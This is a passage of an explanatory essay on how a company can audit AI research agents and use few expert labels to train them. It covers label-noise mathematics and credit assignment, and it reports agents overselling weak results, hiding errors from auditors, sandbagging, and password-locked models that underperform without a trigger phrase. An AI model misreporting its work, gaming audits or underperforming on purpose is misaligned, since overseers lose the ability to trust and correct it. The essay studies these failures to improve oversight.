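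But the gap takes too long to measure on ordinary work. Thorough audits would find hard-to-see errors in 3% of outputs before training and 4.5% afterwards. With the same error limits as in the earlier calculations, telling those rates apart would take about 920 audits even without false flags, or 15 years at five audits a month.

Testing agents on research tasks with known answers, such as the recently finished projects that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, would be quicker. Agents could attempt them before and after a round of training, and auditors could judge the results without knowing the answers. If approval rose by 14 percentage points and correctness stayed the same, the company would know that training had mainly made the work look better. With 250 tasks in each round, chance alone would typically change the approval rate by only 4 or 5 points. But 250 research projects cost far more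 than 250 programming puzzles. The test would also leave out much of the work that auditors find hardest to judge, because that work is less likely to have a clear answer.

A held-out audit also loses its value if the company uses it to choose between models. Suppose engineers train ten equally flawed versions, and auditors check 20 outputs from each. At a flag rate of 13.5%, there is a 43% chance that at least one version gets no flags. If the company releases that version, it may mistake a lucky result for better quality. Over many releases, choosing this way also favours models whose errors the held-out auditors miss, even though the auditors' labels are never used in training.

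If auditors can judge only the less important part of a fuzzy task, the company's best policy may be to audit it for information and train on other tasks instead. This policy, the equivalent of Holmström and Milgrom's fixed salary, won't remove the hidden errors, but it avoids rewarding them.

### Fresh auditors and replication

New auditors help only if they notice things the previous ones missed. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one of the rewards for the reading task came from anonymous visitors to a website. The trained model also misled evaluators whom the researchers had recruited separately, because the two groups shared enough weaknesses.

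Suppose instead that a company has five specialists, each of whom recognises a different fifth of the hard-to-see errors. Each flags errors in her own fifth 80% of the time and the other hard-to-see errors 10% of the time. If a randomly chosen specialist audits each output, she will flag hard-to-see errors 24% of the time on average and sound work 10% of the time. The mix of auditors means that training can now favour sound work, even though no individual auditor has become more accurate. Five specialists who all recognised the same fifth would also average 24%, but training on their labels would not reduce the other four-fifths of the errors.

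In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt reports that a separate reviewer seemed to judge the finished project less accurately when the system running his agents had used regular AI reviews to decide what to do next. He thinks work optimised against one kind of review may also be better at passing another. If so, a company should choose held-out auditors whose methods differ as much as possible from those that shape the work, for example by having them examine the raw data before they read the report.

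Replication goes further because a second team can ignore the original report's arguments and run a new experiment, whose result doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned to present weak findings. Apart from cost, the main drawback is that true findings can fail to replicate by chance. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it will wrongly flag 20% of true findings. And if replication determined the reward, agents could score well by studying questions with safe, obvious answers. Replication is better suited to checking a few influential results than to supplying most of the training labels.

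### Rewards tied to later outcomes

Training on true correctness worked well for Wen and colleagues because they had the answers. A research company sometimes gets an answer later. For example, if an agent claims that a new training method saves computing power, the next large training run can show whether it does, regardless of how the agent worded its report.

Such rewards arrive late and are hard to divide fairly. If a training run combines 30 changes and does better than expected, the result alone doesn't show which of the 30 reports were right. The company could test the changes one at a time, but then it would be paying for replications. It also learns little about advice it rejected, because it never sees what would have happened if it had followed that advice.

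Success is harder to measure in safety research, because the outcome that matters may be whether a dangerous model causes harm after its release. Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to reduce overselling where success is fairly easy to measure, but doubts that this pressure alone will fix the problem where it isn't. Research on making models more capable could then become more reliable while research on making them safe lags behind.

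He also warns that the remedy, training on long-run outcomes, could teach a model to hide problems for longer or to interfere with how people measure success. The records of those outcomes therefore need the same protection from the agents as the audit labels. Where neither outcomes nor direct judgement is adequate, Bowkis and colleagues look to methods that break a judgement into easier parts, including debate between models.

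### Credit for admitting doubt

Greenblatt almost never saw a model say that it was unsure whether it had done a good job. Agents could be rewarded for accurately estimating how likely their reports are to be sound, but if accuracy is measured against the auditor's label, they learn to predict that label. In the running example, auditors pass sound outputs and hard-to-see errors at the same 90% rate, so an agent would get the most reward by stating 90% for both, even if it could tell them apart.

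Rewarding agents for naming specific flaws may work better, because many flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm. An auditor who would have missed a poorly tuned rival method can check it quickly if the agent reports that the method ran on its default settings. Under the simple reward, though, admitting this lowers the agent's average reward, from 0.9 to 0.2 if the admission raises the chance of a flag from 10% to 80%.

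Suppose the company changes the rules so that an output that passes earns 1, an output with a disclosed flaw earns 0.5, and an undisclosed flaw that the auditor finds incurs a penalty P. An agent that doesn't disclose a hard-to-see flaw earns 0.9 − 0.1P on average, so disclosure earns more if P is above 4. This works only if a second check clears every sound output that the auditor wrongly flags. Otherwise a sound output also earns 0.9 − 0.1P on average, and the agent would earn more by reporting flaws that don't exist.

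The credit should also depend on what the agent does about flaws it could fix. Greenblatt's agents sometimes answered criticism by calling unfinished work a "documented limitation" or leaving it for the future. If every caveat earned credit, agents could fill their reports with caveats and skip the difficult parts of the task. This kind of reward also can't get a model to disclose a flaw it doesn't recognise.

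Auditors can also ask an agent whether it followed all its instructions. When Greenblatt did this, the agent typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Asking takes almost no effort, and the answer can show an auditor which part of a project most needs checking. But if each admission lowered the agent's reward, training would discourage admissions, so the company should keep at least some of these answers out of training.

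## How audit results become training

An audit verdict affects future reports only after engineers use it to change the model's weights. They can train the model to imitate a corrected report, reward it according to the auditor's grade, or train a second model to grade the reports that nobody checked. These methods differ in how much of the auditor's time they need and in what goes wrong when she makes a mistake.

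### One turn of the cycle

On Monday, an agent finishes a report comparing two ways of detecting dishonest answers. On Friday, the company randomly selects five of the week's 250 reports for audit, including this one. The following week, an auditor finds that the agent ran the rival method on its default settings, and she grades the report as degraded. Either engineers record a reward of 0 or the auditor writes a corrected version. At the end of the second week, the engineers update the model on all five results and deploy it. The updated model produces the third week's reports, which the company samples in the same way.

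The report waited to be sampled, then to be graded by the auditor, then for the model to be updated. The earlier calculations for weekly retraining used a latency of 250 outputs, which assumed that grades were ready as soon as the week ended. Here the agents produce about 500 outputs before the grade has any effect. The better of the earlier bounds grows with the square root of latency, so doubling the latency raises the worst-case loss from learning by about 41%. Updating the model every day would shorten only the last wait.

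By then another update has taken place, so the grade also describes an older model's work. This does little harm while successive versions behave alike. But if training has changed how the agents behave, old grades may concern mistakes the agents no longer make. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends collecting labels during training, instead of relying on a fixed set, when the labeling budget is small.

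### Imitating a corrected output

Fine-tuning on a corrected report can show the model work it would never have produced by itself. But the auditor has to be able to do the research as well as judge it. In the example, she would need to tune the rival method, rerun the comparison and rewrite the conclusion, which could take days instead of the two hours she spent reading.

Correcting only the report's text would be quicker but could make things worse. If the corrected report includes the claim that the rival method was carefully tuned, and the model is trained only on the finished report, it may learn to write that claim whether or not it did the tuning. The training example therefore has to include the commands, the results and the decisions in between. The model will also copy any error the auditor overlooked, and imitation can make it worse on tasks where it is better than she is.

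A less resource-intensive option is to train the model to imitate the reports that pass. If auditors checked all 1,000 monthly outputs in the running example, 865 would pass, including 10 with easy-to-see errors and 45 with hard-to-see ones. The share with easy-to-see errors would fall from 5% of all outputs to 1.2% of those that pass, but the share with hard-to-see errors would rise slightly, from 5% to 5.2%.

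### Rewarding the grade

Reinforcement learning requires less work from the auditor because she only has to judge the agent's own attempts, but it depends on differences between those attempts. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model try the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If every attempt gets the same grade, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

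This uses up audits quickly. With 20 audits a month, auditors could grade four attempts at each of five tasks. At the overall flag rate of 13.5%, all four attempts at a task would get the same grade 56% of the time, so only about two of the five tasks would affect the model. The engineers could instead compare each grade with the average over all tasks, which needs only one attempt per task. But then an honest failure on a hard problem would look like bad work.

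The reward can also favour well-hidden errors, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. And it can't strengthen a good habit that never appears in any attempt, whereas a corrected example can demonstrate that habit.

### Predicting the auditor's grade

Engineers train a reward model to predict the grade an auditor would give. It can grade the 980 outputs a month that nobody audits and the repeated attempts that reinforcement learning needs. But even a reward model that predicted every grade perfectly would miss the errors that auditors overlook.

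The copy also needs examples to learn from. A year of 240 audits yields about 32 flagged reports, of which only 11 are degraded. Ten of those have easy errors and one has a hard error.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give a simple argument for why training on imperfect grades can still help. Suppose each update makes an output more likely in proportion to how far its predicted grade is above average. To a first approximation,

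change in true quality = step size × covariance of true quality and predicted grade

The covariance is positive if better outputs tend to get better grades. If a sound report counts as 1 and a degraded one as 0, a grader that copies the auditors perfectly starts with a covariance of 0.0315. If training then shifts the errors to 5 easy and 75 hard ones per 1,000 outputs, as in the earlier illustration, the covariance falls to 0.0032, so the same step improves quality only a tenth as much.

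A real reward model also becomes less accurate as training goes on, because the outputs of the model being trained stop resembling those the reward model learned from (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward model's scores keep rising while the behaviour no longer matches what people prefer. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking for it with human judgements that were not used in training.

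Ye and Benton tested a cycle meant to keep the reward model accurate. They trained a model against a reward model, collected expert grades on the trained model's latest outputs, updated the reward model with them and continued training. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an alignment project. In the other, the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote short stories. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. Training directly on its grades raised scores by 18 points for the plans and 39 for the stories, using up to about 100,000 grades. Ye and Benton then measured how much of this gain they could get with fewer grades.

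| Method | Share of the gain, research plans | Share of the gain, stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained grader, same instructions as the expert | 39% | 8% |
| Grader with a rubric, revised during training | about 35% | up to 35% |
| Grader fine-tuned on 3,000 expert reviews, then 1,500 more per round | 100% | about 80% |

The form of the feedback made a large difference. On the stories, a reward model that learned only from the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 training steps after every update, even with as many examples as the largest fine-tuning run. Another that learned only from the written comments did as well as one that learned from both. A comment that a rival method was untuned identifies a flaw the reward model can check for in other reports, which a score of 40 does not. Auditors who have already spent hours on a report should therefore write down their reasons.

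The experiment's results are encouraging for the method, but audits would supply labels too slowly. At 20 audits a month, the first 3,000 reviews would take 12 and a half years. The experiment also used short plans, which are much easier to review than finished projects, and an AI expert, which may be easier for another AI to imitate than a human expert. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They also found that over-optimisation was difficult to reverse, so a company would need expert grades to notice it early.

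### One grade for thousands of steps

A research project can take an agent thousands of steps, such as opening a file, starting a run or rewriting a paragraph. *GraphHCA* (2026) defines credit assignment as working out how much each decision contributed to the final outcome. The simplest methods give every step the same credit. If an agent took 2,000 steps and its only serious mistake was accepting the default settings at step 412, a failing grade also makes it less likely to repeat the other 1,999 steps.

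With enough projects this evens out, because the harmless steps also appear in projects that pass. But the audit grades provide very little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A grade that comes out as "degraded" 13.5% of the time contains 0.57 bits on average, so a month of 20 grades contains at most 11.4. Identifying one step among 2,000 takes 11 bits, so an auditor who writes "step 412" supplies almost as much information as a month of grades.

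Researchers have proposed several ways to use a final grade to judge individual steps. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model looks back over a finished attempt and judges its own steps. With a model of 7 billion weights, this improved the success rate over GRPO by 7.7% on a simulated shopping site and 13.8% on household tasks described in text. *GraphHCA* compares the chance of success before and after each step. If 60% of attempts that reach a certain point succeed, but only 30% of those that then take a particular step do, that step was probably a mistake. This works when many attempts pass through the same situations, which happens in a small simulated house but rarely across research projects.

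The tasks tested so far are also much shorter than research. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that researchers have evaluated the methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents often take 50 to 100 or more and research agents run experiments for days. Most methods assume that a program can check the final result. The survey calls credit assignment "largely unsolved" when the final reward comes from an uncertain reward model, as it usually would in research.

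### Grading the work in stages

Auditors can also grade parts of a project separately. *TRCA* (2026) does this for simulated tasks by scoring single steps against a rubric, because a pass or fail at the end doesn't show how much each action contributed. A research company could split the eight hours for a thorough audit into four two-hour checks of the design, the code, the results and the write-up. Five projects a month would then produce 20 grades, each covering a much shorter stretch of work. The auditor could also stop a badly designed experiment before the agent runs it.

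Adding checks makes it more likely that sound work will be flagged by mistake. If each of four independent checks has a false-flag rate of 10%, 34% of sound projects will get at least one wrong flag. The auditor must also judge each stage before she knows how it turns out, so she may reject an unusual design that would have worked. Training on her judgments would then teach agents to propose designs that look familiar.

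If the company gives a point for every approved stage, an agent can earn more by splitting easy work into extra stages. The company can avoid this by rewarding the change in the estimated chance that the final report will be sound. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.9, rises to 0.95 after the design, falls to 0.3 after the code, and ends at 0 when the report turns out to be degraded. The rewards are +0.05, −0.65 and −0.3. They add up to −0.9, the final value minus the starting one, and extra stages in between would not change that total. Most of the penalty falls on the code, where the project went wrong. This method depends on accurate estimates, so an agent that can make a weak design look promising will still earn credit for it.

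### When most attempts have no grade

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of open problems, describes this shortage of grades as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but its performance on all of them counts. The graded attempts may be selected at random, or the agent may request grades where they would help it most.

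The simplest approach is to ignore the ungraded attempts and apply ordinary reinforcement learning to the rest, but the survey predicts that this would be very slow. The company would then learn from only 20 outputs a month and discard the other 980. A reward model is one way to use the ungraded attempts. An agent can also learn from them how its environment works. An unaudited project still shows how long a training run takes or which settings make it crash, even if nobody knows whether its conclusion was right.

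The survey suggests that agents could learn which easily measured signals predict a reward that is hard to measure, and when to trust them. A cleaning robot whose real reward comes from a detailed inspection might find that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result, and that looking for visible dirt is easier still. The survey argues that rare but reliable inspections could even encourage honesty, because hiding a mess under the rug would break the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, though this depends on the inspectors looking under the rug.

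These were proposals. The suggested first experiment was to reward an agent on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, and see whether it learns nearly as fast as usual. The company grades only 2% of its outputs, and its tasks are far harder.

### What a label is worth in the worst case

Label-efficient prediction gives exact answers to a simpler version of the problem. A learner faces T tasks and has N fixed strategies, for example 100 procedures for comparing two methods. It picks one strategy for each task and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. It can get feedback on only m tasks, but for each of those it learns how well all N strategies would have done. Regret is its total loss minus that of the best single strategy. An opponent may choose all the losses in advance.

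A good method is to give the strategies equal weights at first and choose among them at random in proportion to their weights. For each task, the learner asks for feedback with probability m/T. If it does, it multiplies the observed losses by T/m, because one graded task has to stand for many ungraded ones, and then lowers the weights of the strategies that did badly. With a learning rate η, its average regret is at most

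ln N / η + ηT² / (2m)

The first term is the cost of starting without knowing which strategy is best. The second comes from the noise in the scaled-up losses. They can be as large as T/m but appear only a fraction m/T of the time, so their average square is at most T/m. Adding that up over T tasks and multiplying by η/2 gives the second term. The best choice of η is √(2m ln N)/T, which makes the bound

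T√(2 ln N / m)

*Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) proves the same bound for a closely related problem. In that version, the bound doubles if the learner must never exceed its label budget, rather than keep to it on average. For 1,000 tasks and 100 strategies, the bound is about 680 with 20 labels and 215 with 200. Feedback on all 1,000 tasks would lower it to 96.

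Dividing by T gives a bound on the average regret per task that depends only on the number of labels and strategies. To guarantee an average regret of 0.1, the company would need 921 labels, or almost four years of audits, whether its agents produced 1,000 outputs a month or 10,000. The total loss would still be ten times larger at the higher rate. The number of strategies matters much less, since increasing it from 100 to 10,000 raises the bound by only 41%.

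No method can do much better in the worst case. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) established matching upper and lower bounds for a fixed number of labels. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) quotes the lower bound as a constant times T√(ln(N−1)/m) and says that choosing at random when to ask for a label is the best policy in the worst case.

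Corrected answers can help a learner more than grades do. Russo and colleagues let the learner see the best choice for a task before it acts, much as an auditor might correct a report before anyone uses it. With 200 such answers, their bound falls from 215 to 115, but with 20 it does not improve.

Easier problems also need fewer labels. Castro and colleagues study yes-or-no predictions and request a label more often when the strategies disagree. They almost always request one when the weighted vote is split evenly, about 36% of the time when it is split 90 to 10, and about 4% of the time when it is split 99 to 1. When one strategy beats all the others by an average margin of Δ on every task, the method needs roughly √T/Δ² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 tasks and a margin of 0.5, that is about 126. But for a margin of 0.1, the formula gives more labels than there are tasks,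 so the method saves nothing.

This policy would be risky for audits, because strategies that share a blind spot agree, so few of their results would be checked. It may also help little with language models. Ye and Benton tried choosing the examples on which their grader was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert, and did no better than when they chose at random.

### Why the bound doesn't predict how a language model learns

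The theory assumes that each label shows how every strategy would have performed, but an audit grades only the report that the agent wrote. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) analyses both kinds of feedback, and its bound is about √N times larger when the learner sees only the loss of the strategy it chose, where N is the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, the bound would be about ten times larger, making the guarantee for 20 or even 200 labels useless. Like the earlier regret bounds, the theory also assumes that the labels are correct, and low regret means little if none of the strategies is any good.

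In other respects the theory is far too pessimistic, because no opponent arranges real research tasks to defeat the learner. Mitra and Gopalan show that regret can be much lower when the best strategy's losses vary little. A learner with 100 labels for 10,000 tasks can then have a regret of about 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The bound also treats the strategies as unrelated and equally promising at the start. A language model has already learned from earlier training what a fair comparison looks like, and one correction can change its behaviour on many similar tasks. N has no natural value for such a model. Counting every possible setting of its weights as a strategy gives an absurd result: with 8 billion 16-bit weights, the bound would guarantee nothing until the company had collected about 177 billion labels. Ye and Benton achieved most of the possible gain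 on a model of that size with a few thousand labels.

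## How few audited labels can remove underperformance

A research agent that can run a fair experiment but often doesn't may need only a few labels to improve. In experiments with models that researchers had trained to underperform, a handful of good examples often restored performance. A company that does 20 audits a month could therefore have enough labels, provided the examples are good and the agent already has the ability.

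### Bringing out an ability and teaching one

Suppose an agent can tune a rival method properly but usually leaves it on its default settings. Training only has to make the agent choose tuning over the defaults, and a single correct example can in principle be enough to show which of the two behaviors is right.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain this in terms of information. A learner that considers 1,000 rules equally likely needs log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to identify the right one. An example that fits only one of the rules supplies all 10 bits, because it eliminates the other 999. A language model may often be in this position. It could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which kind of answer the task calls for.

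Teaching a new ability takes longer because the examples have to cover the material. If a task involves n separate concepts and each random example illustrates one of them, the learner needs an average of

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

examples to see every concept at least once. Towards the end, most examples repeat concepts that the learner has already seen. For 50 concepts the average is 225 examples, or 11 months of audits at 20 a month, even if one example of each concept is enough.

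Donoway and colleagues offer these calculations as simplified illustrations, but experiments on real models support the same conclusion. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited how many weights training could change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting between a few thousand and tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Changes that small probably can't hold much new knowledge.

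Quick gains can also be superficial. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model learns the expected format of an answer sooner than it learns to get the answer right. After training on three corrected reports, an agent may have learned little more than their layout. An early rise in the share of reports that pass is therefore weak evidence that the experiments have improved.

### Password-locked models

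To find out how many examples restore a hidden ability, researchers need models whose true ability they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a particular phrase.

The researchers started with models of about 7 billion weights and, for most tasks, trained a strong version to do the task as well as possible. They trained a much weaker model, usually with a billion weights, on the same task. Then they trained another copy of the larger model to imitate the strong version when the prompt contained a password and the weak model when it didn't. The password was usually "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Without it, the locked model gave poor answers, but the researchers could add it at any time to see what the model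 could do.

Next they tried to restore the model's performance without the password by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, which are good answers for the model to imitate. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for programming and mathematics, and the other two main tasks came with reference answers.

| Task | Problems available | Demonstrations needed | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Often one | Small |
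| Solving maths problems step by step | 12,500 | Often one | Small |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | A few | Large |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred | Small |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations because each answer contained little information. A choice among four letters provides at most two bits, while a full solution shows the model many successive decisions.

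The large gap on explaining faulty programs had a different cause. The locked model had learned its best explanations through reinforcement learning, and it probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. Demonstrations from the strong version of the model closed the gap. An agent could have similar trouble imitating a human expert's corrected report if the expert works in a way the agent can't easily follow.

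The trigger could also be the form of the problem. One model solved maths problems well in English with standard notation but poorly in Spanish with plain-text formulas, and a few demonstrations restored its performance just as easily. This is closer to what might happen in a company, where an agent could be careful on one kind of project and careless on another without any code word.

Later researchers have also succeeded with only a few demonstrations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) restored full performance in every underperforming test model with a single correct demonstration, provided it came from the task where the model underperformed. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several methods and found that fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt helped somewhat, but directly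 adjusting the model's internal activity did not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) disputes that last result for multiple-choice reasoning, using a more selective way to adjust the activity. Even so, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the most widely adopted approach.

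### Whether better work spreads to other subjects

Auditors can't provide examples of every kind of research, so a company needs improvements in one area to carry over to others. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area and measuring performance in the rest. In mathematics, training on one area worked as well as training on all of them. It usually did on the multiple-choice questions too, though the results varied by subject. A model locked on both programming and mathematics recovered on both after training on only one.

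Performance also recovered across areas when each had its own password, although those locks had worked less well before the training. One explanation the researchers offer is that the model represents correct answers in general more prominently than correct answers in a particular subject, such as biology. Training on a few correct answers may therefore strengthen a general tendency to answer correctly.

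But underperformance can spread in the same way. When the researchers left one category of problems out of the locking, the model still did badly on it without the password. Restoring performance on that category took about as many demonstrations as on a category included in the locking.

Against diffuse threats, a general habit helps much more than a narrow rule. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that applies to only a fraction of inputs improves average performance by that fraction of its full effect. Suppose 10% of a company's research outputs are degraded, with errors equally common in all types of work. Honesty tests make up 5% of the research, and a month of corrections halves the rate of degraded outputs in those tests. The overall rate falls to 9.75% if agents learn only how to run honesty tests, but to 5% if they become equally careful in all their work.

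### Grades instead of demonstrations

Most audits produce a grade but no corrected version. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried to restore performance using only correct-or-incorrect grades of the model's own answers. In one method, called expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. They repeated the process with the updated model, for 50 rounds in all.

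If 10% of the answers are correct, the correct ones will, on average, just fill the 64 places. If 1% are correct, they will fill about six places, and the researchers fill the rest with randomly chosen wrong answers. That training set is still about ten times as accurate as the model's usual work, so the model can start the next round with higher accuracy. If no answer is correct, the model can't learn anything from the grades.

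This explains why reinforcement learning was less reliable than demonstrations. Reinforcement learning restored most of the lost performance in programming and in explaining faulty programs, but it did worse in mathematics because the billion-weight model that the locked model imitated was very bad at maths. A model locked to produce random text generally failed to recover. The researchers also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but had trouble getting it to work. Reinforcement learning was much more effective after fine-tuning on a few medium-quality demonstrations.

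A full run of expert iteration used 32,000 grades, which a company doing 20 audits a month would need 133 years to collect. Some models may have recovered well before the end of the run, but collecting even 1% of those grades would take 16 months.

Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to turn one project into a demonstration, including the experiments. Twenty two-hour audits take the same time, so four demonstrations would use four months of the company's budget. If research behaved like the programming task, four demonstrations would be a much better use of that time than 80 grades. The company could divide its hours between demonstrations and audits, since it still needs random audits to find out which faults to correct.

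### Learning from a weaker teacher

Experts can't always demonstrate work as good as the agent's own best. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model to teach a stronger one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the standard measure of success:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the performance the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

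In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was still often right. However many demonstrations they saw, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but worse than they were with the password. They may have surpassed Llama-7B because its mistakes were hard to reproduce in full. But they learned enough of those mistakes that more demonstrations of the same quality couldn't raise them to their performance with the password.

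A weak teacher does even worse on unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes teachers that were trained on one kind of data and then labeled another. In 11 of 19 tests with different kinds of corrupted images, the student performed worse than its teacher. The same could happen with auditors whose experience comes from human research, so a company should check how accurate their labels are on AI-written projects.

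### The cost of random mistakes

Random mistakes are less damaging than a teacher's consistent ones because a company can average them out, but it needs more labels to do so. Count a label of "sound" as +1 and "degraded" as −1. If random mistakes flip each label with probability η (eta), the average label for a sound output is

(1 − η) × 1 + η × (−1) = 1 − 2η

and for a degraded output it is −(1 − 2η). The difference between good and bad work therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, while individual labels vary roughly as much as before. Random variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the company needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many to see the smaller difference equally clearly.

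| Labels flipped at random | Difference that remains | Labels needed, compared with perfect labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |

These figures assume that sound and degraded outputs are about equally common. When most outputs are sound, correct labels vary little, so random flips add variation as well as hiding the difference. If 10% of outputs are degraded and mistakes flip 10% of labels, the company needs 2.6 times as many labels as it would with no mistakes, instead of 1.6 times.

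Label noise matters even when the model only has to choose between two habits it already has. A single label would settle the choice if it were certain to be correct. If 10% of labels are wrong, the majority of three labels is right 97% of the time. If 30% are wrong, it takes 15 labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time, and if 40% are wrong, it takes about 65. A company that relies on a single label therefore has to be very sure that the label is correct.

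Auditors miss real errors and flag sound work at different rates, so the remaining difference is the sensitivity minus the false-flag rate. For easy-to-see errors in the running example, a two-hour reading leaves a difference of 0.7, which requires about twice as many labels as perfect auditing. For hard-to-see errors, the same reading leaves a difference of zero, so no number of two-hour readings is enough. The eight-hour check raises that difference to 0.5, which requires about four times as many labels as perfect auditing.

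Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the same difference controls reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares several attempts at one task. When the difference is positive, training gradually removes bad answers. When it is zero, training has no direction, and when it is negative, bad answers take over. They confirmed the change of direction at zero by training a 3-billion-weight model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its grades.

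Their theory predicts that random mistakes slow learning without changing its end result. Training time is roughly inversely proportional to the difference, so halving the difference about doubles the training time. This effect is milder than in the rule for labels, which squares the difference, because the theory follows the average update, as if each step used a very large number of graded attempts. A company with 20 labels a month also has to overcome the random variation in such a small sample.

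False flags slow training most in its late stages, when nearly all the work is good and most penalties therefore fall on good work. If graders never reject good work, the share of bad answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the training time, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as much training. If they sometimes reject good work, the same reduction takes ten times as much. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that automatic checkers in mathematics often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Checking flagged outputs a second time would therefore help training as well as measurement.

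### Paying for better labels

When each label takes hours of expert work, the company has to choose between more labels and better ones. Suppose a two-hour audit gives the wrong label 30% of the time at random, and an eight-hour audit 10% of the time. Getting as much information as one perfect label provides would take 6.25 short audits or about 1.56 long ones, which is 12.5 hours either way. The longer audit is worth its extra time only if it lowers the error rate below 10%, or if it reveals errors that the short one consistently misses.

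Having several people audit the same output is less efficient than having each audit a different one. If three auditors each have a 30% chance of a random mistake, their majority verdict is wrong 21.6% of the time. The company would then need about 3.1 majority verdicts, or 9.3 audits, to match one perfect label, compared with 6.25 single audits. When the labels are used as rewards, it is therefore better to audit more outputs once each. Demonstrations need more checking, because the model will imitate every step.

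Experiments with real labelling mistakes are less encouraging than the theory of random mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined claims that models can learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier data set were correct. Once they removed those, a model trained only on wrong answers scored 8–10% lower than one trained on correct answers. Even when only 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%.

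They also tested five algorithms that might have made training more robust. With half the answers wrong, none did consistently better than ordinary GRPO, not even one that was designed to correct for random mistakes and was given the true error rates. That correction assumes that every grade has the same chance of being wrong. When a question's answer key is wrong, every correct attempt fails and every attempt that matches the key passes, so repeating the question doesn't average out the mistake.

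The model itself had produced the wrong answers in this experiment, so it could easily reproduce them. It earned 149% more reward when trained with them than when trained with correct answers. Auditors could have the same effect if they share an agent's bad habits, because the agent would earn high grades for continuing to work as before.

Correcting labels improved models' scores even without additional examples. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from a widely used dataset for training models to write database queries. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty answer, a second checked it, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 answers, or 62%. Five models with between 32 billion and 685 billion weights scored 5.7–12.1% lower when trained on the original answers than on the corrected ones.

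A company that audits 20 projects a month would need two and a half years to label 600 projects once, and longer if a second person checked each one. Zhu and Kang caution that they tested only tasks with definite answers, so they can't say how sensitive training on open-ended work would be.

### From short tasks to research

Research agents may have much of the ability that these methods need. An agent that can explain why an untuned baseline is unfair probably knows roughly how to avoid one, so a few corrected projects might be enough to change its habits. Those corrections would help much less with an agent that can't think of a better hypothesis.

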